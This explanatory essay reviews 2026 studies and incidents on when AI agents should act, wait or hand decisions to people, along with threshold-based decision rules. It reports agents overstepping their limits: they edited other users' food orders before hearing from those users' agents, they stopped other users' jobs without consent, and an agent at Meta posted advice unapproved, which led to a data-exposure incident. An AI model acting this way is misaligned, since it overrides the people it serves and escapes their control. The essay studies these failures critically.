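Offering information is a weak commitment, because the group can ignore it. Schumann, Bader and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) with groups of four or five baseball fans. The groups had four and a half minutes to chat online and forecast a game that evening, and they covered 34 games over five sessions. Half of the groups also had an agent called Scout, and the halves swapped after every question.

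Scout followed the chat, searched the web for facts missing from the discussion, and posted them with their source. It did not recommend a forecast. A language model rated how urgently the group needed information. Scout could reply quickly if someone voiced a specific doubt, but it waited a while after its own last message before posting general background. It wrote 18% of the messages in its groups, slightly less than an average human member.

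The groups answered two types of question. The error in the table is the distance between the group's forecast and the result, both measured on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Question | Right without Scout | Right with Scout | Change in error with Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team will win, and by how much? | 60.0% (33 of 55) | 76.4% (42 of 55) | −0.22 (25% lower, p = 0.006) |
| Will the total number of runs be above or below the bookmakers' figure? | 44.9% (22 of 49) | 41.2% (21 of 51) | +0.11 (not significant) |

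In one chat, the group favoured the Boston Red Sox and doubted San Francisco's pitching. Scout reported that San Francisco's pitcher had done well in recent games. The group still chose Boston but predicted a narrow win, and Boston won by two runs. Scout's report favoured the losing team but still led to a good forecast, because the group could weigh it against what it already knew.

Schumann and colleagues suggest that Scout helped only where the fans knew enough to use its facts. The fans' forecasts of total runs were worse than a coin flip even without Scout. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and the difference between Scout's effect on picking winners and its effect on forecasting total runs was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). When they analysed both question types together, the benefit for picking winners was not significant either (p = 0.073).

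The study also had no version of Scout that spoke only when asked, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from initiative and how much from web search. Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, the company that supplied the chat platform and the agent. The participants' impressions don't help much, because in 77% of survey responses after the sessions they said the groups with Scout made the smarter forecasts, although Scout improved only one of the two question types.

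### One wrong answer bars the whole team

An agent makes a stronger commitment when it uses up a chance that its teammates share. Gor and colleagues ran quizbowl tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. Any person or agent could interrupt a question to answer it without consulting the others, and under the usual quizbowl rules, a wrong answer barred the whole team from answering that question again.

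An agent on such a team therefore needs higher accuracy than a solo player. Let $p$ be its chance of being right and $h$ the chance that a teammate would answer correctly later if the agent stayed silent. With the usual scoring, interrupting is worth $15p - 5$ points on average and silence is worth $10h$, so interrupting pays only when

$$p > \frac{1 + 2h}{3}$$

If its teammates would never get the answer, an agent helps the team by interrupting when its chance of being right is above the usual one third. If they would get it 40% of the time, its chance must be above 60%. The agents in the tournaments were right in 70.6% of their interruptions. At that accuracy, interrupting helped the team only if the other members would have answered fewer than 56% of those questions correctly. This calculation leaves out the opposing team and the bonus questions that a right answer earns.

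One question began with a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An agent interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's teammates immediately asked to mute it.

A muted agent could not interrupt for the rest of the game, but its team still saw its suggestions on the bonus questions. On these questions, the people answered first, then read two agents' suggestions and made the final decision. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen agent's suggestion 59.4%, and their final answers 81.7%. A team could therefore benefit from an agent's knowledge without letting it answer for everyone. The agents' confidence contributed little to this improvement. When teams relied on it to revise an answer, they were right only 52.3% of the time.

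Muting agents helped eight of the nine teams. The exception was a strong team that muted its agents too readily. Gor and colleagues estimate that the teams achieved 79% of the points they would have gained with perfectly timed muting. These estimates are uncertain because nobody knows whether a person would have answered correctly if the agent had not interrupted first.

Teams muted an agent later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases, when it might already have lost them points, and too early in 18%, by an average of 9.8 questions. Gor and colleagues also report that muting came an average of 3.4 questions too early overall, which is inconsistent with these figures, so the exact timings are doubtful.

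In a game with twenty questions, where each mistake loses a few points, a group can reasonably use an agent's past mistakes to decide when to mute it. The shop can't learn about the log agent this way, because the first wrong restart erases the orders.

### An irreversible poison

Werewolf is a version of the party game Mafia in which the hidden minority are werewolves and the other players form the good side. The witch, who is on the good side, can poison a player. The poison can't be undone, and if she picks the wrong player, she kills an ally.

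Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, gave nine agents running a DeepSeek model a belief tracker. This is a separate program that estimates each player's role from claims, votes and deaths, and shows an agent its main suspects. If $b$ is the current probability that a player has a certain role, an event changes it to $b'$ as follows:

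$$\ln\frac{b'}{1-b'} = \ln\frac{b}{1-b} + w\,d\,c$$

Here $w$ is the weight of that type of event, $d$ is how strongly the event counts as evidence for or against the player having the role, and $c$ is the credibility of its source. Suppose a player has a 30% probability of being a werewolf. If a trusted player's accusation adds 0.8 to the log-odds, the probability rises to 49%. If the accuser is half as credible, the accusation adds 0.4 and the probability rises to 39%. Gao and colleagues set these factors by hand, so the probabilities may be poorly calibrated.

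They played 200 games with the tracker and 200 without it, using the same random seeds.

| | Without tracker | With tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the witch used poison | 29 | 11 |
| Poisoned an ally | 22 | 4 |
| Poisoned a werewolf | 7 | 7 |
| Games won by the good side | 20.5% | 39.0% |

The witch used poison less often with the tracker, and the whole reduction was in wrong uses. It was right 24% of the time without the tracker and 64% of the time with it. If killing an ally does as much harm as killing a werewolf does good, poison helps on average only when the witch is right more than half the time.

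Gao and colleagues warn that these counts are small. The 95% interval for the share of wrong uses runs from 58% to 88% without the tracker and from 15% to 65% with it, so they treat the result as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size. The drop from 29 uses to 11 is less likely to be due to chance than the change in accuracy.

It is also unclear why the witch improved. The agents' choices matched the tracker's top suspect only 21% of the time. In further tests, the good side won 25.3% of games when only its members had the tracker, but 31.3% when only the werewolves had it. If the tracker worked mainly by helping its users identify roles, the good side should have won more often when its members had it. Perhaps reading a list of uncertain suspects makes agents more cautious, whoever is on the list.

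Fewer wrong poisonings also can't explain all of the good side's extra wins. With the tracker, the good side won 37 more games but poisoned only 18 fewer allies. Even if each avoided poisoning had turned a loss into a win, that would account for only about half of the gain.

Instructing the agents more strongly to follow the tracker did not help. In 80 games with the stronger instruction, agents chose the top suspect 28% of the time, compared with 25% under a milder one. The good side won 36.2% of games instead of 41.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Gao and colleagues suggest that the top suspect was often barely ahead of the next one, so the instruction could turn a near tie into a confident choice.

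### Changing someone else's order

All members of the good side in the Werewolf games want the same result, but agents that work for different people may have different goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied groups of 4, 8 or 16 simulated users, each with their own agent, who placed a shared food order or booked a restaurant or trip. In each of 25 scenarios, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or paying more than an even share of the rent. The agents could message each other and edit the shared order.

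The comparison was a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. An override is an edit that goes against a user's request and makes that user's part of the order worse, such as by removing an item they asked for.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Request honoured, coordinator | 88% | 75% |
| Request honoured, separate agents | 44% | 37% |
| Team runs with at least one override | 72.5% | 74.0% |
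| Overrides of another user's items before any message from that user's agent | 97.0% | 96.6% |

The last row shows that the agents almost never had permission from the agent concerned, because that agent had not yet written to them. Overrides were also common with two GPT-5.6 models (64.5% and 76.9% of runs). The set-up encouraged some initiative, since users in one of the food scenarios told their agents to make any necessary decisions without waiting for them.

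Telling the agents the rules did not stop the overrides. Paliskara and colleagues repeated the runs with house rules in the agents' instructions. In the food orders, these included a rule against changing another person's items without permission from that person's agent. The share of honoured requests rose to 58% for Opus and 61% for Sonnet, but 73% of Opus runs and 58% of Sonnet runs still had an override. More than 90% of the overrides of other users' items still came before any message from that user's agent.

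Paliskara and colleagues don't claim that the overrides caused the gap between the teams and the coordinator. Agents often repaired the damage, and by checkout the request was back in place in 45% of the Opus runs and 36% of the Sonnet runs that had an override.

A more direct problem was that agents placed the order before reading their messages. Across four models, the agent that placed the order was either the requesting user's own agent or had been sent the request in 94–99% of completed runs. But messages could arrive too late for it to read them, and it could see the request when it ordered in only 47–67% of runs. The final order honoured the request 56–68% of the time when the agent could see it, compared with 19–36% when it could not.

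Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed runs with different controls:

| Control | Opus runs that now succeeded | Sonnet runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain rerun) | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while the agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Requiring the agent to read its messages before committing made a large difference, but restricting who could commit made almost none. In the shop, a similar control could block the restart while the log agent has unread messages. This would save the orders only if the metrics agent had already sent the graph and the log agent then took it into account.

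### When agents do too little

Holding back also hurt some groups in the same study. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, an agent could get an urgent patient seen only by moving a routine appointment. A case counted as a success if the agents booked the urgent visit in time and found a new slot for the displaced patient. When agents missed the deadline, Sonnet's had often offered the urgent patient a place on a waiting list, given self-care advice or suggested the emergency department, while Opus's had tended to book a later day.

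Missing information did not fully explain this. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the Opus agent handling the case already had all of them in 57% of the missed cases. Paliskara and colleagues then instructed the agents to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet. Both did better than their coordinators, which reached 84.3% and 74.2% without these instructions.

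Agents also did too little when they had to share a limited computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding a lead agent that set priorities raised the Claude teams' scores at every team size.

In this setting, overriding others could benefit the group. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it. The user whose job an agent stopped still lost out, so whether the interference was harmful depends on whether one counts the group's total or each user's share. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

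A general instruction to "take more initiative" could therefore help in the clinic, where the agents had a procedure for moving routine appointments and finding those patients a new slot. The same instruction could do damage in the shared food order, where agents changed other people's choices before hearing from those people's agents.

### Are the persuasive agents the accurate ones?

Initiative would be less risky if the agents that steer a discussion were usually right. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this. The researchers gave 12 models a 70-item questionnaire about situations such as negotiations and public speaking. Scores near 100 mean a model prefers to persuade others, and scores near 0 mean it prefers to accommodate them. The models then played Werewolf in groups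 of eight, with random roles and 72 games per model.

| | Models nearer the persuasive end | Models nearer the compliant end |
|---|---|---|
| Other players' roles identified correctly | 35–42% | 44–53% |
| Games won | 40–51% | 54–57% |

So the more persuasive models were less accurate in this game. But the questionnaire measures a model's description of how it would behave, and He and colleagues did not measure whose arguments the other players followed. All the scores lay between 86.0 and 94.6, so the "compliant" models were compliant only compared with the others. The models also differed in ability. GPT-3.5, by far the oldest, was among the five most persuasive, and its mistakes may be due more to its age than to its style.

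He and colleagues also assigned the roles deliberately, in six line-ups of 20 games each. They conclude that compliant models make better werewolves because they attract less suspicion. The werewolves won 45% of games in two line-ups with more compliant werewolves and 10% in two with more persuasive ones. However, the reported hit rates imply that the two lowest-scoring models, GLM-4 and Doubao 1.5, were the werewolves in two line-ups. That pair won 45% of games in one and 20% in the other. The werewolves that won 10% appear to have been GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, so the models' age is again a possible explanation.

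These results give no reason to expect the most influential agent to have the best answer. In Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold's debates, speaking first gave an agent a large advantage, whichever side it argued. The log agent finished first, so it would have had that advantage.

### Two incidents at companies

In March 2026, an agent's unrequested advice led to a security incident at Meta. The Information reported that an engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from a colleague on an internal forum, and that the agent posted its answer there without approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a second employee followed the advice and so gave unauthorised employees access to company and user data for nearly two hours. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says the access lasted more than two hours.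 Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that no user data had been mishandled.

The engineer had asked for the analysis but had not asked the agent to post it. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer, someone could have checked it before others relied on it. A person acted on the advice before anyone corrected it, so being able to retract the post easily did not limit the harm.

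An agent's mistake contributed to one of several outages of Amazon's shopping website and app. Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The public account doesn't say whether the tool offered this advice unprompted, so the case is better evidence of people relying on an agent's mistake than of harm from an agent's initiative.

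The extent of the problem at Amazon is also in dispute. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted this reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI.

In both companies, a person, not another agent, acted on the bad advice. The evidence that other agents would do the same comes from tests, such as those by Xie and colleagues, in which planted errors spread through teams of agents.

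## How can a system decide whether to act, wait or hand over?

At Meta, an employee acted on an agent's advice before anyone had checked it. A decision rule applied between an agent's answer and the action can prevent this. In the shop, the rule would determine whether the system responds to the diagnosis "memory leak" by restarting the server, letting the agents keep working or calling the engineer. The rules in this section come from 2026 studies that tested them on question sets, text games and recorded computer use, not on live servers. Each rule compares a number with a threshold, so it depends on how well past cases predict the next one.

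### A budget for wrong actions

In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the user sets the highest acceptable probability that the system acts and is wrong. Three agents debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. Beforehand, the developer runs the debate on many questions with known answers, and after every round a program stores the leading answer's level of support, its lead over the second answer, and whether it was right.

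The system then handles a new question as follows:

1. The agents debate for one round, and the program calculates the support and the lead.
2. It finds the 128, 256 and 512 stored debates that looked most similar after the same round.
3. For each of these three groups, it takes the share of right answers and subtracts two safety margins.
4. If the highest of the three results reaches the required level, the system acts on the leading answer. Otherwise the agents debate another round. After the fourth round, the question goes to a person.

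The result of step 3 is a lower bound on the probability that the leading answer is right:

$$L = \max_{k}\left[\hat{q}_k - b_k - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(12/\delta)}{2k}}\,\right]$$

Here $\hat{q}_k$ is the share of right answers among the $k$ most similar debates. The margin $b_k$ allows for differences between those debates and the current one. The last term, from Hoeffding's inequality, allows for luck in a sample of $k$ cases, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that this allowance is too small. The 12 counts the combinations of four rounds and three group sizes, any of which could give a misleadingly good result. With 512 similar debates, 97% of them right, $b_k = 0.03$ and $\delta = 0.03$, the lower bound is 0.97 − 0.03 − 0.077 = 0.863.

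The budget $\beta$ has three parts:

$$\beta = \delta + \alpha + \varepsilon$$

Suppose the shop accepts an error budget of 0.10. It reserves 0.02 for a failure of the statistical allowance ($\delta$) and 0.03 for information that the support and the lead leave out ($\varepsilon$). That leaves 0.05 for ordinary wrong answers ($\alpha$), so the system may act only if the lower bound is at least 0.95.

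This budget limits wrong actions as a share of all cases, including those the system hands over. Wrong actions can make up a larger share of the cases in which the system acts. Wang and colleagues prove that this share is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon + \delta/p$, where $p$ is the share of all cases in which the system acts. With the shop's split, the limit is 12% if the system acts in half of all cases and 28% if it acts in one case out of ten.

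The proof assumes that new questions come from the same source as the stored ones, that $b_k$ is large enough, and that the summary loses no more than $\varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues can't prove the last two assumptions from the data, so they look for evidence against them. One check compares predictions based on the support and the lead with predictions that use two further numbers, but those numbers mostly follow from the first two, so the check could hardly detect missing information. In the shop, three agents that agree because they read the same log file would look just like three that had checked the log, the disk and the recent updates.

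### How many past cases a 95% threshold needs

Even under ideal conditions, the shop's threshold of 0.95 requires a lot of data. Suppose the program looks only once, at one group of similar cases, all of them right, and $b_k$ is zero. The statistical margin must then be no more than 0.05:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.02)}{2k}} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \ge 783$$

With 12 looks, the number rises to 1,280. A single wrong answer among them, or any allowance for differences between cases, raises it further.

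Wang and colleagues do not meet this requirement. They set $\delta$ to 0.03 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.02, so a budget of 0.10 again requires a lower bound of 0.95. Their largest group has 512 cases, which limits the bound to about 0.92 even if every case is right. Their system therefore handed over every question at that budget. Larger groups would not have solved the problem on two of the benchmarks, because the system had only about 1,000 stored debates to search.

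Hoeffding's inequality is loose when nearly all answers are right, so a different formula would need far fewer cases. If the true accuracy were below 95%, the chance of 77 right answers in a row would be less than 2%, so 77 cases without an error are enough for one look, and 125 are enough for 12 looks. Wang and colleagues describe a tighter bound of a similar kind but expected only a modest gain from it. Even 77 cases may be too many for the shop, which would need more than three years to collect them at two serious faults a month. The cases would also have to resemble the current fault.

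### What the larger budgets achieved

Wang and colleagues allowed larger budgets so that the system could act. They set each benchmark's budget to a multiple of the agents' error rate after the last round. The agents were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

| Benchmark | Error rate after the last round | Budget | Required lower bound | Questions acted on | Right when acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
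| LogiQA (logic) | 24% | 31% | 0.74 | 27.9% | 88.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 16% | 38% | 0.67 | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| ARC (school science) | 5% | 22% | 0.83 | 75.5% | 97.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 8% | 33% | 0.72 | 84.4% | 96.4% |

All four budgets are higher than the error rate in the second column, so a system that acted on every final answer would have stayed within them. The guarantee adds no protection at these settings. The high accuracy in the last column comes from the cautious margins. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the system used only 9–12% of each budget, but they had chosen the budgets so that it would use at most 10% on the training data.

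A test on MMLU-Pro with a budget of 15%, just below the 16% error rate, is more informative. The system acted on 29.8% of the questions and was right on 98.0% of those, so wrong actions made up 0.6% of all questions.

The calculation was no better than a simple threshold at choosing which questions to act on. Wang and colleagues adjusted a threshold on the support for the leading answer until it acted on about as many questions as their method. The threshold's accuracy on those questions was within 0.4 percentage points of the method's on every benchmark in the table. They claim their method has the advantage that a user can state a limit in advance instead of searching for a threshold on every task. However, they set the limit for each benchmark by searching through 20 multiples of the error rate.

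Tying the budget to the error rate also allows the most mistakes where the agents perform worst. When Wang and colleagues set a separate budget for each subject, the budget for maths was 14%, and the system handed over every question. The budget for law was 80%, and the system acted on 74% of the questions but got only 73% of those right. For one set of translation questions, the budget was 119%, which permits an error in every case.

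### When to offer help

An agent can also help without taking a decision away from anyone, by offering information. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, study an agent that watches a person write code, write text or go about daily tasks, and sometimes offers help. The agent estimates the probability that the person needs help, $p_{\text{need}}$, and the probability that they would accept the offer, $p_{\text{accept}}$. If an unwanted offer costs $C_{\text{FA}}$ and a missed chance to help costs $C_{\text{FN}}$, it should speak when

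$$p_{\text{accept}} \ge \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + p_{\text{need}}\,C_{\text{FN}}}$$

The threshold for speaking depends on the relative costs of missing a chance to help and making an unwanted offer, just as the break-even accuracy depends on the costs of two mistakes. Suppose a missed chance costs twice as much as an unwanted offer. If help is 90% likely to be needed, the agent should speak when its offer is at least 36% likely to be accepted. If help is only 20% likely to be needed, the offer must be at least 71% likely to be accepted. In the shop, the metrics agent would readily post its disk graph while the others were stuck, but hold it back once they had nearly finished the repair.

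When the estimate is close to the threshold, the agent reasons at greater length before it decides.

Fu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,800 examples, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher model, and tested it on 233 recorded clips. The table's false-alarm rate is the share of offers that were unwanted.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Wanted help that the model offered |
|---|---|---|
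| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 26.7% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with PRISM | 22.9% | 98.9% |

Three language models voted on whether an offer was wanted, and their verdicts matched those of seven human volunteers on 89% of a sample. When people judged the offers, the false-alarm rate was 25.9% for PRISM and 29.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

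PRISM's false-alarm rate was only about four percentage points lower than that of the same model before training. The larger gain was in missed chances to help, which fell from 26% to about 1%. Both probabilities contributed to the low false-alarm rate. When the agent used only the probability of acceptance, 62.5% of its offers were false alarms, which Fu and colleagues attribute to people accepting useful suggestions that come at a bad time. When it used only the probability of need, the rate was 29.1%.

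It is unclear whether the experiments tested the formula above. An appendix gives the threshold in the program code as

$$\frac{p_{\text{need}}\,C_{\text{FN}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + p_{\text{need}}\,C_{\text{FN}}}$$

This threshold rises with the need for help, so the agent would be less willing to act when help is more likely to be needed. In the example, the threshold would be 64% when help is probably needed and 29% when it probably isn't. With the untrained model, a threshold that varied with need did worse than a fixed threshold of 50%. It produced more false alarms (31.7% compared with 28.2%) and missed more chances to help. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities, but a reversed formula could have the same effect.

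Longer reasoning seemed to help when the agent used it only near the threshold, in about 11% of cases. The false-alarm rate fell from 28.9% to 21.2%, while the 95th percentile of response times rose from 176 to 196 milliseconds. Reasoning at length in every case took 312 milliseconds and produced a false-alarm rate of 24.8%. The size of the gain from selective reasoning is doubtful, because another table lists a false-alarm rate of 26.9% for what appears to be the same setting.

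PRISM's formula also has no term for whether the advice is right. While the shop's server is down, the log agent could correctly estimate that the other agents need help and would accept its suggestion to restart the server. The rule would then let it spread the wrong diagnosis. A developer could use PRISM to decide when the metrics agent should send messages, but would need to check separately that the diagnosis is right before any restart.

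### Passing a step to a stronger model

An agent can hand over a single step instead of the whole task. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a cheap model reasons about its situation and proposes an action. A program then calculates how uncertain the model was from the probabilities it gave to the $L$ tokens of that action:

$$U = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln p_i$$

If an action has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.40. If both probabilities are 0.9, it is 0.11. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the program discards the proposal, and a more expensive model reasons from scratch and chooses the action.

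Piatrashyn and colleagues tested this on 400 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and on 200 MiniGrid tasks, in which the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. The cheap model was Qwen3-80B and the expensive one was GPT-5.2.

| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld tasks solved | Total cost, ALFWorld | MiniGrid tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 68.3% | $9.22 | 85.5% |
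| GPT-5.2 at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.2 at uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16.25 | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 only | 78.3% | $45.21 | 99.0% |

In ALFWorld, the combination did about as well as GPT-5.2 alone for 36% of the cost. In MiniGrid, it solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.2.

Most of the improvement came from consulting the stronger model at all. In ALFWorld, calling it at random steps gave about 70% of the gain. Calling it at uncertain steps solved more tasks but cost more, because those calls tended to come late in a run, when the stronger model had a longer history to read. With either method, each additional task solved cost about 14 cents.

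Calling the stronger model late would be a more serious problem for the shop. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest that the cheap model becomes more uncertain as a failing attempt goes on. In a household game, the stronger model can often still find the missing object after a late call. But if a log agent becomes uncertain only after restarting the server, the call comes too late to prevent the restart.

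The threshold in ReDAct also doesn't depend on how much harm an action could do. Piatrashyn and colleagues chose it so that the cheap model would have handed over about five times per practice task. It is the same for opening a cupboard and for an action that can't be undone. For the shop, a developer could set a much lower threshold for restarts than for reading another log file.

### Stopping a vote early or asking one more question

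A system that has its agents vote can save money by stopping once the result is certain. Suppose five agents choose between two diagnoses. If the system asks them one by one, it can stop when three agree, because the remaining votes can't change the majority. It could save more by stopping whenever the first two agree, but sometimes the other three would have outvoted them.

| Rule | Average number of agents asked | Group is right |
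|---|---|---|
| Ask all five | 5.0 | 83.7% |
| Stop when three agree | 3.9 | 83.7% |
| Stop if the first two agree, otherwise when three agree | 3.0 | 81.9% |

The third rule makes 40% fewer calls but lowers accuracy by 1.8 points. The agents must not see the earlier votes, or an information cascade could start. Asking them one by one also takes longer than asking all five at once, which matters while the shop is offline. If the agents share most of their errors, stopping after two votes loses even less accuracy, but only because the other three votes would have added little.

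At a handover, the receiving agent can ask a question before it acts. Suppose the repair agent is told to restart the server, based on a diagnosis that is right 85% of the time. Restarting at once gains the shop only 0.10 hours on average. The repair agent could first ask the metrics agent whether anything contradicts a memory leak. If this check takes six minutes and exposes 60% of the wrong diagnoses, the average gain rises to 0.45 hours. The gain is still about 0.37 hours if the check also wrongly prevents one in ten correct restarts.

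Without such false alarms, the question is worth asking if it exposes more than about 13% of the wrong diagnoses. The metrics agent is therefore the better one to ask, because it has evidence that could expose the mistake. The log agent would reply from the same error messages and, like the agents that Hao and colleagues tested, might change its answer just because someone asked again.

### When past cases no longer apply

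All these thresholds can fail when the cases change, even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Suppose nine out of ten of the shop's past faults were memory leaks and the rest were full disks. A leak always produces "out of memory" errors, and a full disk does so 40% of the time. When the log agent sees these errors, the chance of a leak is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4} \approx 96\%$$

Restarting then saves about 0.7 hours on average. If an update starts filling disks, so that only half of the faults are leaks, the same errors indicate a leak only 71% of the time, and a restart loses about 0.7 hours on average. The log agent's messages look the same as before, so a program that compares them with old faults would still approve the restart.

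Wang and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this situation because it assumes new cases come from the same source as the stored ones. Fu and colleagues tested a milder change by moving from coding, which dominated the training data, to writing. Before recalibration, the false-alarm rate was 25.2% on coding and 28.6% on writing. Recalibration lowered the rate on writing to 26.6%.

They also deliberately distorted the agent's probabilities. With moderate distortions, the false-alarm rate stayed between 22% and 28%, even though up to 18% of individual decisions changed. When they made the agent extremely optimistic, 46.8% of its offers were false alarms. When they made it extremely pessimistic, the false-alarm rate fell to 11.3%, which would look like an improvement to someone monitoring only that rate, but the agent offered only 37.5% of the help that people wanted.

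The threshold can change the cases it applies to. Piatrashyn and colleagues set theirs using runs in which the cheap model worked alone, and expected about five calls to GPT-5.2 per task, but the ALFWorld test averaged 3.6. Calls made at random also fell short, at 3.7, so the main reason is probably that tasks ended sooner with the stronger model's help. They suggest adjusting the threshold during a trial period with handovers switched on. In the shop, the engineer could record the true cause of every fault, including those the agents handed over, to detect any change in the mix of faults.

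### The cost of handing over too much

A system that hands over every case never takes a wrong action, but it also saves no time. For the shop, both kinds of mistake can be measured in hours. A wrong restart loses five hours, while handing over when a restart would have been correct misses the one hour it would have saved.

The next table shows the hours saved per 100 faults, calculated from these values and Wang and colleagues' results. This assumes that the shop's faults are as hard for the agents as the benchmark questions. The last column is for a simple threshold on the support for the leading answer. Wang and colleagues tuned this threshold to keep wrong actions within 15% of all cases.

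| Benchmark | Their method, 15% budget | Their method, 30% budget | Simple threshold, 15% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 26 | 46 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 68 | 67 | 51 |
| ARC | 0 | 74 | 74 |

On MMLU-Pro, the simple threshold acted on 97% of the questions and made so many mistakes that it lost most of the benefit. The paper's method did better with a 15% budget, but it handed over many questions that the agents would have got right, so the larger budget saved more time. On ARC, the agents were wrong on only about 4% of the questions, but the method still handed over every question at the 15% budget and saved none of the 74 hours that the simple threshold would have saved.

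The ranking changes with the time lost to wrong actions and to delay. If a wrong restart lost 50 hours, the simple threshold would lose about 119 hours per 100 faults on ARC, and handing over everything would be better. A limit on wrong actions doesn't reflect this, because it counts errors without comparing the time they lose with the time lost to delay. The shop therefore has to estimate both before it can choose a sensible limit.
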